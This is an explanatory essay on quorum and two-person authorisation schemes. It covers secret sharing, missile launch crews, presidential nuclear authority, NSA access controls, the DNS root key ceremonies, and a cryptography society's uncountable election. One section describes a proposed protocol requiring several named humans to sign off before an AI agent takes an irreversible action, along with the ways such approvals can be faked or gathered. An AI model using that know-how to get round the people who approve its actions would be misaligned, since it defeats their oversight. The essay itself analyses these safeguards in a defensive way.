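Even when implemented perfectly, these cryptographic methods count keys or shares, not people. Shamir saw this as useful. He suggested giving a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, so that with a threshold of three the president could sign cheques alone. By the same method, one person with thirteen shares could meet a threshold of thirteen. A key also doesn't have to belong to a person. In Smith's account, an organisation or a software agent may control a part of such a system.

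Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, proposes a way to tie each approval to a different person and to one specific action. He wrote it for AI agents with the power to do things that nobody can undo. It works as follows:

1. An organisation enrols named people, each with a signing key on a personal device, and draws up a policy that lists who may approve the action and in what role.
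2. The system sends each approver a fresh challenge, tied to a *hash* of the proposed action. A hash is a short code computed from the full details, and any change to the details changes the code.
3. The approver unlocks the device, for example with a fingerprint or a PIN, and signs.
4. Before acting, the machine checks that every signature is valid and refers to the same action. It also checks that no name or device key appears twice, that the person who requested the action is not among the approvers, and that there are enough of them. If any check fails, it refuses.

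Each signature also covers the policy in force at the time, so nobody can collect two approvals under a policy that requires three and then lower the requirement to two.

The check for repeated keys catches one device enrolled under two names but, as Schrock acknowledges, not one person with two devices enrolled under two names. Whether thirteen names belong to thirteen people therefore depends on enrolment, when somebody has to meet the applicants and check their identities. An official who can enrol people without supervision can invent the approvers he needs. Schrock also accepts that the scheme cannot prevent collusion or the coercion of a whole quorum, and he forbids anyone who implements it from claiming otherwise. In those cases, it provides a signed record of who approved.

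Schrock warns against treating secret sharing as a substitute for multi-person authorisation. Rebuilding a secret proves that enough shares were combined, but not that different people, or even one person, reviewed the action.

Schrock's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The July 2026 version expires in January 2027, and its intended status is informational, so even final publication would not make it a standard. The evidence for it is also limited. Three programs must agree on a set of test cases, but they share one code repository, so Schrock does not count them as independent. A separate formal analysis covers only a two-of-two quorum.

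### What "simultaneous" can mean

Two people holding spring-loaded switches act at the same time. Digital approvals arrive one after another, so a designer has to replace "simultaneous" with conditions a computer can check.

The simplest limit on timing is a shared window. Schrock's default allows fifteen minutes between the first approval and the last. A window alone does not prove that an approval is fresh, because someone could have prepared it earlier and given it a later timestamp. To prevent this, the system can issue a one-time challenge, an unpredictable number that each approver has to sign. He cannot sign before the system issues the number, and he must sign before the window closes.

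An attacker might also submit a genuine approval twice. Fernandez sent his software the same approval 1,000 times within the 300 seconds allowed by its time check. With only that check, the software accepted all 1,000. When it also recorded the ID number of each approval it had used, it accepted only the first. His rule for approvals by several people includes the check for reused numbers but not the time check, so as he defines it, signatures could accumulate over weeks.

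Partial approvals need to expire as well. Suppose twelve people approve an action and the thirteenth refuses. If the twelve approvals stayed valid, an attacker could wait months for a chance to steal one more key. Under Schrock's rule, the twelve approvals authorise nothing, and once the window closes, all thirteen people have to start again. This is safer, but one late approver can waste the efforts of the other twelve.

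Shares of a secret do not expire, so a thief could collect them over several years. Shamir's remedy is to issue new shares of the same secret from a new polynomial. In the earlier example, the dealer might change to 5 + 8x + x², which gives shares of 14, 8 and 4 that still produce 5. But a thief who stole the first person's old share, 10, and later stole the new shares 8 and 4 would calculate 30 − 24 + 4 = 10 instead of 5. The keyholders must destroy their old shares, because any three of those would still rebuild the secret.

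Time windows also depend on a clock. Schrock notes that a timestamp is only a claim by whoever applies it. For approvals that must follow a set order, he offers an option in which each person signs a hash of the previous approval. This proves the order without a clock, but not how much time passed. If one administrator controls the clock behind all the timestamps, that person becomes another single point of control and can make approvals given a week apart appear ten minutes apart.

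Even if the clock is accurate, a fifteen-minute window is long enough for one person with thirteen borrowed phones and their PINs to approve on all of them, one every 75 seconds. Cutting the window to ten seconds would leave less than a second per phone, too little for one person working by hand, though perhaps not for a program with access to all thirteen keys. Thirteen honest people could meet that deadline only by agreeing on a time in advance and counting down together.

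## Two-person rules in missile launch, nuclear plants and secure networks

The officers who would launch America's land-based nuclear missiles work in two-person crews, in underground launch centres some distance from the Minuteman missiles they control. They act simultaneously by counting down to a set time. The Air Force wants this arrangement to ensure that the missiles launch whenever the president orders it, whatever gets in the way, and never otherwise, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an article for one of its missile wings. Every threshold has to balance the risk of failing to act when authorised against the risk of acting without authorisation, and the missile force has worked hard to avoid both.

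### From message to launch

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes today's procedure roughly as follows.

1. A command centre, usually the one at the Pentagon, broadcasts an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the chosen strike plan, the time to launch, codes that prove the order is genuine, and codes that unlock the missiles.
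2. The two officers in each crew compare the first set of codes with a sealed card. They keep the card in a safe with two locks, and neither officer can open both.
3. They enter the number of the strike plan into their computers, which gives the missiles their targets, and use the second set of codes to unlock them. An officer whom Wiese interviewed compares unlocking a missile to cocking a pistol.
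4. At the set time the officers turn their keys together, which sends the missiles a "vote" to launch.
5. A missile launches when it has votes from two crews.

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the same routine at Delta One, a Cold War launch centre that is now a museum. The commander called out the message one character at a time, and the deputy checked and repeated each one. They then turned their keys in switches 12 feet apart. Wiese describes a crew turning a key and three other switches simultaneously, too many controls for one officer to turn alone.

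Delta One's crew would have finished the whole sequence in less than five minutes, and Knight-Boyle reports that missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

### Two votes from five crews

A squadron has fifty missiles and five crews. Each crew can vote to launch any of the squadron's missiles, according to a photo caption in the Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. A launch requires votes from two of the five crews, and both officers in a crew must act together to cast its vote, so at least four officers in the launch centres must act.

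This is stricter than letting any four of the ten officers launch, because the four must make up two complete crews. If an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each officer, independently of the others, his chance of controlling two complete crews is about 0.00006. His chance of controlling any four officers is about 0.001, some sixteen times as high. He would also need the codes that unlock the missiles, which the crews receive only with the launch order.

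The number of refusals needed to stop the squadron's crews from launching depends on how the refusals are spread. Four are enough if each comes from a different crew, because only one crew is then able to vote. Knight-Boyle notes that a launch would go ahead even if six launch officers refused to take part, which is true if the six make up three whole crews.

Even four well-placed refusals might not prevent a launch, because the Air Force can use an airborne command centre in place of its underground crews. At Delta One, the second vote could come from this aircraft instead of another crew. According to Wiese, the missiles can also be set to accept radio commands from such an aircraft, which could launch them if every underground crew had been compromised.

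Besides withholding its own vote, a crew can try to inhibit a launch, which gives honest officers a way to resist two corrupt crews. But a single crew with an unconditional veto could disable the squadron, so the Air Force lets several launch centres together override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. Several corrupt crews could also use this override against an honest one, if they had the codes.

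Launching a submarine's missiles reportedly takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. For decades, a crew that had lost contact with its commanders could launch without outside codes. According to Knight-Boyle, the Defense Department did not finish fitting coded locks to all these missiles until 1997. Before then, protection against an unauthorised launch at sea depended largely on the crew. The four officers live together for months and three of them answer to the captain, so they are much less independent than four strangers.

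The Air Force also screens people with access to nuclear weapons. Its Personnel Reliability Program removes officers who seem more likely than others to launch without an order, and those who seem less likely to turn their keys when ordered. This screening makes sense if the order is right, but it is a common cause of failure if the order is wrong, because all ten officers are likely to obey.

Launching a missile takes two people, but the Air Force lets one officer nap on duty while the launch centre's blast door is shut. Both must be awake when it is open, in case an intruder comes in. For much of a shift, the centre therefore relies on the shut door in place of a second guard. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *leaving the door open to more scrutiny* reports that the Air Force punished two crews, one in North Dakota and one in Montana, over breaches involving the door. With one officer asleep,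 the centre would not meet NIST's definition of two-person control, which requires both people to keep watch continuously.

### One person decides

All these officers carry out one person's decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, the president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear attack, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. An aide always nearby carries a briefcase with prepared attack plans and equipment for reaching the command centre. The president proves his identity with a code from a plastic card known as "the biscuit", but the procedure includes no test of whether he is sober, sane or right. The command centre could send his order to the crews within about a minute.

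This concentration of power began partly as a safeguard. Knight-Boyle argues that Harry Truman took control in August 1945 because he had been left out of much of the planning for the atomic bomb and wanted to prevent a trigger-happy general from causing needless devastation. In 1948 the National Security Council put the president's authority in writing. During the Cold War, speed became the main argument for keeping this power with the president. Missiles from Russia could arrive in around thirty minutes, and missiles from submarines near the American coast in about half that time. Once the military has detected and assessed an attack, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

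The need for speed is a much weaker argument when the president wants to strike first. Some members of Congress and outside analysts argue that he would have time to consult Congress. Bills introduced in 2025, such as the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, would limit his authority to use nuclear weapons first, but the Congressional Research Service finds no current legal barrier to first use apart from the laws of war.

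In late 1973, during Richard Nixon's presidency, Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later argued before a board of inquiry that a launch officer does not need to know whether an order is lawful. The board recommended his discharge, and he left the Air Force in 1975. General Russell Dougherty said that Hering had made his obedience depend on his own judgement of the order. Hering insisted that he had always been willing to turn his key and had only wanted to know what checks there were on the president.

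The two-person rule could not resolve his question, because it only lets each officer check that the message is genuine and that his partner is following the procedure. An improper order from a real president would pass both checks. Adding more launch officers would not help, because they would all compare the same codes and get the same result.

The officers are also poorly placed to judge the order for themselves. Knight-Boyle points out that crews in underground bunkers would have almost no information about why the president had given it or whether the United States was under attack. Military law requires them to disobey an illegal order, but they are taught to presume that orders from above are legal. The penalty for disobeying a legal order can be five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. For these reasons, turning a key is weak evidence that an officer consents to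 the launch.

The people who could question an order are higher up, at the command centre and at Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. General Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if the president called without warning to order an attack, the officer who took the call should ask for more information and bring in senior advisers. "I can't imagine that they would just say, 'You got it, boss,'" he said, though he conceded that it was theoretically possible. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal. Kehler's view is reassuring about an order given outside a crisis, but Knight-Boyle worries more about a president who behaves erratically in a real one, when time is short and a strike is easier to justify.

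Two senior officials have tried to add a second person to the president's decision to launch. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, told the military to check with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, if Nixon ordered a launch. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers to call him if they received a nuclear order from Donald Trump. In Knight-Boyle's view, officers would not have had to follow either instruction. Milley told Congress later that year that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the "chain of command". An adviser whom the president may legally ignore does not raise the number of people needed to authorise a launch above one.

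### When the one person is missing

Requiring one particular person's consent also means that an enemy can prevent a response by killing that person. Early in the Cold War, presidents dealt with this through *predelegation*, which let commanders use nuclear weapons without a fresh order in certain circumstances. In 1956 Dwight Eisenhower allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved wider instructions that let some commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him in time.

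Each of these commanders became another person who might start a nuclear war alone. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned John F. Kennedy in 1961 that a commander facing a large Russian military action could start one if he could not reach the president. From 1957 to 1968, some standing orders also called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if only one of those countries was responsible. In October 1968, all the advisers who met Lyndon Johnson to discuss these orders recommended changing them, and he did.

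Later presidents withdrew the remaining permissions, and the last formal one appears to have ended in 1992. Better warning systems and communications helped by making it more likely that the president could give an order himself. Knight-Boyle calls this history one of trial and error. For most of it, the choice was between relying on one person and relying on any one of several. A quorum, in which several people had to agree and none was indispensable, would have avoided both, but its members would have had to reach one another and agree within minutes.

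### Rules for rooms, secrets and commands

Other two-person rules protect places, materials and computer commands. The table compares the missile crews' rule with four of them.

| Rule | What it protects | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman launch | The act of launching | Two officers in each of two crews act together |
| No-lone zone | A room or area | At least two authorised people, who can see each other and the sensitive equipment |
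| Two-person integrity | Secret codes and the keys to them | Two people present whenever anyone handles the material, and two locks on its container that no one person can open |
| Payment-card dual control | Cryptographic keys and similar material | Two or more people working together, with equal responsibility for protecting it |
| NIST dual authorization | Commands and other actions that an organisation selects | Two authorised people, each able to detect a wrong procedure |

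The no-lone zone and two-person integrity are American military rules, but civilian operators apply the same idea in nuclear power plants and in laboratories that work with dangerous germs. A door with two locks is not enough there, because a technician who has entered properly can still close the wrong valve or steal a sample. The second person therefore has to stay and watch, and must know enough about the work to recognise a mistake. They can also call for help if the technician is hurt. However, a reactor operator who sees danger should be able to start an emergency shutdown without finding a colleague first.

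Payment companies and computer administrators need two people for a different reason. Someone who copies a cryptographic key leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed. An administrator's command can take effect on thousands of machines before anyone else sees it. In both cases, the second person has to be involved beforehand because a later inspection may find nothing or come too late.

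These rules usually stop at two people. One likely reason is that the second person brings most of the benefit. Suppose again that an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each person, and that there is also a 0.1% chance that a single event compromises everyone. The chance of compromise is then 5.1% with one person working alone. Requiring a second person reduces it to 0.35%, and requiring a third reduces it only to 0.11%. If each person is available 90% of the time, the chance that everyone needed is available falls from 90% with one person to 81% with two and 73% with three.

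The other reason is cost. Keeping one post filled day and night takes more than four full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and an employee works about forty. A two-person post needs at least nine employees, and a thirteen-person post would need 55, before allowing for holidays or illness. A scheme that calls thirteen people together a few times a year is much cheaper, but it can't protect a control room where somebody has to act every hour.

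Even a two-person rule can be hard to sustain. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft. Many aviation authorities and airlines responded by requiring two people in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant had to come in whenever a pilot left. Some authorities later reduced the requirement to a recommendation, and by 2017 German airlines had dropped the practice. The rule did not require the flight attendant to be able to tell whether the remaining pilot was flying correctly, as NIST's definition would.

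Software makes it easier to require more approvers, because they do not have to be in the same room. Amazon's cloud service, for example, lets a customer choose how many members of a team must approve a sensitive operation, such as accessing a vault of backups. The team members must still be available and pay attention, and receiving the request on a screen does not make either easier.

### The NSA after Snowden

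The US National Security Agency (NSA) adopted two-person rules after Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The Defense Department put the number at about 1.5 million. In June 2013 the agency began a programme of forty security measures called Secure-the-Net. One change required two parties to be present for certain functions, according to *a whole lot of inspector general scrutiny on intelligence community networks* (2016), from the national security blog emptywheel.

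Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general to find out whether the programme had worked. The resulting audit, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), is now public with many passages blacked out. The auditors examined the seven of the forty measures that they thought mattered most for security. They concluded that the NSA had carried out two effectively, two partially and three ineffectively.

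Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms, where the agency keeps its servers, was one of the partial successes. The auditors tried to get into the equipment racks at four sites. At three of them, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, they found unlocked racks and other unsecured equipment. The agency also had no guidance on managing keys and did not supervise people and equipment inside the rooms closely enough. The auditors did not choose the sites at random, so their findings show that the problem extended beyond one office but not how common it was across the agency.

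A locked rack matters because two people in a large machine room may not be watching each other. If one goes to the far end of the room, the other can work alone on a server in an unlocked rack. Controlling access to the room also doesn't prevent an administrator from working alone on the server from a desk elsewhere. Preventing that requires a second approval for the command, or at least tight limits on who can give such commands.

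The NSA had trouble with those limits too. Before the theft, it did not know how many people had *privileged access*, the extra powers that let administrators change or control a system. Its first count came from a spreadsheet kept by hand, which the agency no longer had by the time of the audit. In 2013 it withdrew these powers from some users and made them reapply. It then reported that it had reduced the number of privileged users, but the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that the number rose steadily once people began to re-enrol.

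The same thing happened with the employees authorised to move data on removable devices such as memory sticks. The agency had lost its list of these employees when the file became corrupted. It asked everyone who wanted the authority to apply, counted fewer applicants than its unsupported estimate of the previous total, and declared the reduction complete. The number of authorised people then grew over the next twelve months. *Watchdog* (2017), a summary of the audit in the trade publication FCW, reports that the agency cut the number of system administrators. System administrators are only some of the people with privileged access, and the auditors found no reliable evidence that the larger group had shrunk.

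In June 2015 the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures, but the auditors found that it had only partly carried out some of these. The agency replied that it was proud of how much it had improved in a short time, and that no single tactic could remove every threat. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General agreed that some risk would always remain, but said the agency should have developed a strategy for the programme and a way to measure its progress. A senior NSA technology official repeatedly told the auditors that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks. The agency assessed the risks to its systems in April 2016, nearly three years after starting work on the measures.

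## Running a quorum: the internet's root key and a lost election key

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures so that software can check that nobody has altered the answers. The signatures form a chain that starts at the root key. This key signs the keys that the company Verisign uses to sign the list of top-level domains, such as .org.

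Anyone can watch people use the internet's root key, whereas the public learned how the NSA's two-person rules worked only through a redacted audit. IANA, which manages the DNS root for the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), usually holds four signing ceremonies a year, according to its *Root KSK Ceremonies*. It broadcasts each one live and publishes the script.

### A signing ceremony

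IANA keeps the key in hardware security modules at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has seven crypto officers, keyholders from organisations independent of ICANN, IANA and Verisign. Under IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), a ceremony goes roughly as follows.

1. A *ceremony administrator*, who carries out most of the script, enters the safe room with an *internal witness*, who checks that the administrator follows it.
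2. Two *safe security controllers* give access to the modules and to the officers' smart cards. IANA appoints two people to each controller's post, so each has a stand-in.
3. Three crypto officers use their own metal keys to unlock safe deposit boxes inside a safe. Three must be present before anyone opens even one box.
4. Each officer takes out a card in a numbered tamper-evident bag, and checks the bag and the box for signs of interference.
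5. The module reads the three cards one after another, with a PIN, and then signs the keys that Verisign will use for the next quarter.

The witness records every departure from the script. After the 23rd ceremony, a crypto officer writing for the Internet Society testified publicly that the participants had followed the script, with two exceptions.

The officers are in the room together, but their cards go into the module one at a time and all use the same PIN. The module therefore cannot distinguish three officers from one person with three cards, so the other people in the room have to notice if one person is using all three.

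### Nine people, three of them outsiders

IANA sets the minimum for a key ceremony at seven people: one administrator, one witness, two controllers and three crypto officers. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, at least two authorised people must occupy the ceremony room while the administrator and witness are in the safe room, so a second administrator and a second witness are also needed. Nobody may hold two roles, so in practice nine people must attend.

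Attendance can be much higher. Slides by Filip, a crypto officer, list fourteen people at a six-hour ceremony in May 2022 and nineteen at one in April 2023. Neither ceremony needed thirteen people to consent.

IANA designed these combinations so that the chance of finding enough dishonest people to misuse the key is below one in a million, if 5% of its trusted people are dishonest. The claim is easy to check for the people on duty at one site. The administrator and the witness must both be dishonest, with a chance of 0.05 each. So must at least one of the two people in each controller's post, with a chance of 0.0975 for each post, and at least three of the seven officers, with a chance of 0.0038:

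0.05 × 0.05 × 0.0975 × 0.0975 × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00000009

That is about one in eleven million, well within IANA's limit. But it assumes that people misbehave independently of one another, and the administrators, witnesses and controllers all answer to ICANN or its affiliate. If pressure from the top made all of them misbehave at once, the only safeguard left among the nine would be the three officers, who are outsiders, and the chance would rise to about one in 270.

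### A jammed safe

On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff doing routine maintenance at El Segundo found they could not open one of the safes. Kim Davies, the head of IANA, postponed the ceremony and wrote in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) that it might move to the replica site in Culpeper. He reported in *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) that IANA discussed the repair and possible new dates the next day with the *trusted community representatives*, its name for the crypto officers and the other outside keyholders.

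A locksmith then spent two full working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). Once the safe was open and a new lock was being installed, Davies announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020) that the ceremony would begin about three days late.

IANA relaxed only the timetable, which its own managers could change, and still required the same people. It had time to wait because it signs keys well in advance. A February ceremony usually covers the keys for April to June, which left about seven weeks to spare.

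The site had spare officers and spare controllers, but they all depended on the same lock, so the second site would have helped and extra keyholders would not. The locksmith also showed that someone with a drill and two days can open a safe without the controllers, so the safe protects its contents only if somebody would notice the drilling.

### A ceremony without the officers

Two months later the equipment worked, but the pandemic kept the officers from travelling. In a published contingency plan, ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" if too few people could meet (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause "high risk of widespread outages", ICANN says*). In the worst case, parts of the internet would have begun to fail in July.

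IANA moved the 41st ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo and held it on 23 April 2020 with as few staff as possible. Four officers sent in the keys to their deposit boxes, and employees used them on the officers' behalf, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, because nobody knew when the officers could meet again.

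The board had approved both changes. The four officers had still consented in one sense, because any of them could have refused to send a key. But everyone in the room now worked for ICANN or its affiliate, so the ceremony used the officers' keys without an independent person there to check it. An officer could watch the broadcast from home but could not inspect a bag or stop someone from putting a card into the module.

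Signing further ahead is less dangerous than lending keys, because each signature covers a particular set of Verisign's keys and is valid for at most 21 days. But the officers lose the chance to refuse at the ceremonies it replaces. IANA normally makes no signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. An exception now needs the consent of both IANA and Verisign, including approval from their executives, and IANA must store the extra signatures until they are within 180 days of expiring.

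IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires a policy authority to approve other departures from the rules, and requires a written record of them. The authority's members represent ICANN and its affiliate. In a declared disaster, IANA's management can consent to changes in the procedure, but must document and communicate them. The outside officers have no vote in either case, even though they are there to check the insiders, who are the people most likely to want to do without them. The officers could withhold their metal keys, but a locksmith could open the boxes.

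The officers' role is protected mainly by the fact that they would find out about any such access. The officer who wrote for the Internet Society expected ICANN to be open about it but added that "one has to trust and verify", which is why officers inspect their bags and boxes. A stricter scheme would also require several officers to consent to any exception, which they could do by signed message without travelling.

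The emergency did not permanently lower the requirement. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), adopted that November, still required at least seven people from the same four roles. IANA (2026) announced the root key's sixteenth consecutive audit without an exception, which covered the year to November 2025. The audits are yearly, so the run includes 2020, when IANA held a ceremony that no crypto officer attended. The clean audits are therefore good evidence that IANA follows and records its own procedures, but weaker evidence that outsiders were checking the staff throughout.

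### Replacing the root key

The April 2020 ceremony had to go ahead, but IANA could postpone replacing the root key itself, a process called a *rollover*, which it had planned for 2021. According to a timeline by ICANN's Roy Arends on nog.fi, the rollover was delayed because the community representatives could not travel, and in-person meetings resumed only in 2022.

IANA generated a new key in April 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer was ending support for the hardware modules. It generated another, KSK-2024, on new modules a year later. In the summer of 2026, Wessels and Arends nonetheless described the process as smooth and predictable in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. By then, more than 95% of the DNS servers that report which keys they trust had accepted the new one, according to ICANN.

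KSK-2024 took over on 11 October 2026. ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone to plan, although it was still assessing reports that some systems had been affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives 11 January 2027 as the date for revoking the old key and 22 March for removing it.

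Because of the wait for the full quorum, the old key had signed for exactly eight years, compared with the three that IANA now aims for. The wait was probably worthwhile, since there was no sign that anyone had stolen the old key, and people would have distrusted a new key from the start if it had been made in a room full of surrogates.

### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for cryptographers, could not relax its quorum. In 2025 its members voted online to fill seven posts using Helios, a system that encrypts ballots. The three members of the election committee acted as trustees, each holding part of the key needed to decrypt the result. Voting was due to run from 13 October to 14 November, according to IACR (2025).

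When the election ended, nobody could read the result. In a notice that a mailing-list member reposted under the heading *When your security is too secure*, the association explained that one trustee had "irretrievably lost" his private key, which it called an honest mistake. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, identified him as Moti Yung. The association had required all three trustees' shares so that no two trustees could collude to work out the result or read individual votes. Rules that require every share usually fail this way, because losing one share is enough to prevent decryption.

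ICANN's board could excuse the crypto officers because people enforce the attendance rule. The IACR's rule was built into the encryption, so no board could decrypt the result with only two of the three shares. Building the rule into the encryption protects strongly against a leader who wants to bend it, but also prevents an honest leader from correcting a mistake.

The association voided the election, and its members had to spend another month voting, heise online's *WTF* reported. For the new vote, it adopted a two-of-three threshold and clearer written procedures for trustees, according to Turner on the technology site DIGIT. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the association's president, replaced him.

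A two-of-three rule still works if one key is lost, but it lets two trustees collude to read the votes, which the old rule prevented. The table compares it with the old rule and two alternatives, assuming each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key and a 5% chance of joining a plot to read the votes.

| Rule | Chance that lost keys block the count | Chance that enough trustees collude |
|---|---|---|
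| 3-of-3 | 3.0% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-4 | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

With these figures, the association's change makes another uncountable election a hundred times less likely but collusion 58 times more likely. Adding a fourth trustee and leaving the threshold at three would have protected the count almost as well, with about a fifteenth of the collusion risk of the association's change. It would also have kept the association's promise that no two trustees could read the votes. But the association would have had to find another trustee, and small committees often lower a threshold because that is easier than recruiting.

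### Spares, replacements and practice

Spare keyholders can cover for an absent colleague only if they attend the ceremony themselves. Four crypto officers attended the April 2025 ceremony, which needed three, according to an account by one of them for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. If each officer independently has a 90% chance of attending, inviting four instead of three raises the chance that at least three attend from 73% to 95%. IANA also reserves the following day as a backup, as it did for a ceremony in February 2025, according to its *Root KSK Ceremony 56*.

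Officers and shareholders serve limited terms, so IANA replaces them regularly instead of waiting for someone to fall ill or lose interest. Between November 2023 and November 2025 it replaced five crypto officers and two recovery shareholders, a third of its 21 outside keyholders. Finding successors takes years. Filip first volunteered in 2010 and became a candidate for a reserve list, which involved a background check, in November 2018. He took over an officer's place in May 2022. The IACR, by contrast, had to find a new trustee after the old one had failed.

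When IANA replaced the two shareholders in April 2024, it reissued the shareholders' cards. Otherwise the former holders might have kept working shares, and after several such changes more people could have held shares than the list showed.

Regular use also reveals problems while there is time to fix them. Staff discovered the jammed safe during maintenance, weeks before the signatures would have run out. IANA spreads the work evenly among the people in each role. It also prefers that officers shut a module down with different cards from the ones they used to start it, so that the spares get tested too. The IACR could have asked its trustees to decrypt a test ballot before voting opened, and perhaps another halfway through. A test would not have helped if the key was lost on the last day, but it would have revealed an earlier loss before members had wasted a month.

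### Recovery that is harder than normal use

IANA and the IACR also differ in where they keep the shares. An IANA crypto officer takes home only the metal key to a box, while the card stays in the safe. If she loses the metal key, a locksmith can open the box in front of three officers, and no share is lost. A Helios trustee who loses the only copy of his private key loses his share permanently. Keeping a sealed backup of each trustee's key would prevent this, but if the IACR stored all the backups in one office, whoever ran that office could count the votes alone.

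IANA avoids this with a separate group of outsiders. It keeps encrypted copies of the root key in case the modules fail, and splits the key that decrypts those copies among seven *recovery key shareholders*, any five of whom can rebuild that key. They keep their shares on cards in tamper-evident bags, in widely separated places that they control, so drilling IANA's safes would not produce any shares. An attacker would still need an administrator, a witness and a safe controller to reach the encrypted copies.

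If 5% of the people are dishonest, the chance of finding enough of them to recover the key this way is about one in 680 million, which makes the recovery route roughly sixty times as hard to abuse as the normal one. If IANA had set the recovery threshold at two shareholders to save time in an emergency, recovery would have been easier to abuse than the normal route.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) also lists separate procedures for replacing a safe controller, the person who opens a safe, and for recovering a safe's combination, so staff have steps to follow if someone forgets it.

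If both the modules and the recovery shares failed, IANA would make a new root key instead of breaking into the old one. It would have 48 hours to generate and publish the new key, then give the operators of DNS servers at least 30 days to install it. Verisign would already have at least 33 days of signatures when the loss was discovered. The plan takes 32 of those 33 days, and any server whose operator missed the deadline would stop working.

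## Whether extra people make independent checks

At an IANA key ceremony, a witness follows the script line by line and the crypto officers inspect their own bags and boxes, so several people have a chance to notice a mistake. A thirteen-person scheme would offer thirteen chances, as long as every approver examines the proposed action and refuses if it is wrong. The thirteenth approver adds protection against honest errors only by catching one that the first twelve missed. An error that gets past twelve careful people is probably hard to see, and the thirteenth may look less closely knowing that twelve colleagues have approved.

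### Five levels of dependence

Analysts who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have to quantify this problem. Swain and Guttmann (1980) wrote a draft manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. In it, they call two tasks *dependent* if failure at one changes the chance of failure at the other. They thought it "most unusual" for a checker to be completely independent of the person whose work he checks, but also unlikely that he would repeat all of that person's errors, so they placed three levels of dependence between these extremes.

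*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas from the handbook's final edition (1983). In the table, *N* is the chance that a checker working alone misses an error, and each formula gives the chance that a checker misses it after the previous checker has missed it.

| Dependence | Formula | Chance of missing it too, if *N* = 0.1 | Chance that thirteen in a row miss it |
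|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 10⁻¹³ |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 9 × 10⁻¹² |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.23 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

High dependence works as if the second checker copied his colleague's verdict half the time and looked for himself the other half. If his colleague has missed an error, and he misses it 10% of the time when he looks for himself, his chance of missing it too is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Under moderate dependence he copies one time in seven, and under low dependence one time in twenty.

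If thirteen checkers are highly dependent, the first has a 0.1 chance of missing the error and each of the other twelve has a 0.55 chance. The chance that all thirteen miss it is the product of these, about 0.00008, or one in 13,000. That risk is small, but it is nearly 800 million times the risk with thirteen independent checkers.

Such a long chain is only an illustration, because it goes well beyond the method's usual use. Swain and Guttmann assumed that each task depends only on the one immediately before it. They admitted that this was not entirely valid, but thought the data too poor to justify a more detailed model. The simplification matters a great deal with thirteen people, because it gives the last checker a 45% chance of catching an error that twelve others have missed, the same chance that the second checker had after one miss.

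Their own advice on routine work was much more cautious. They told analysts to assume that a second checker misses half of the errors the first missed, and to give no credit for a third. If the first checker misses 10% of errors, 5% get through whether there are two checkers or thirteen, which is about 650 times the figure from the chain.

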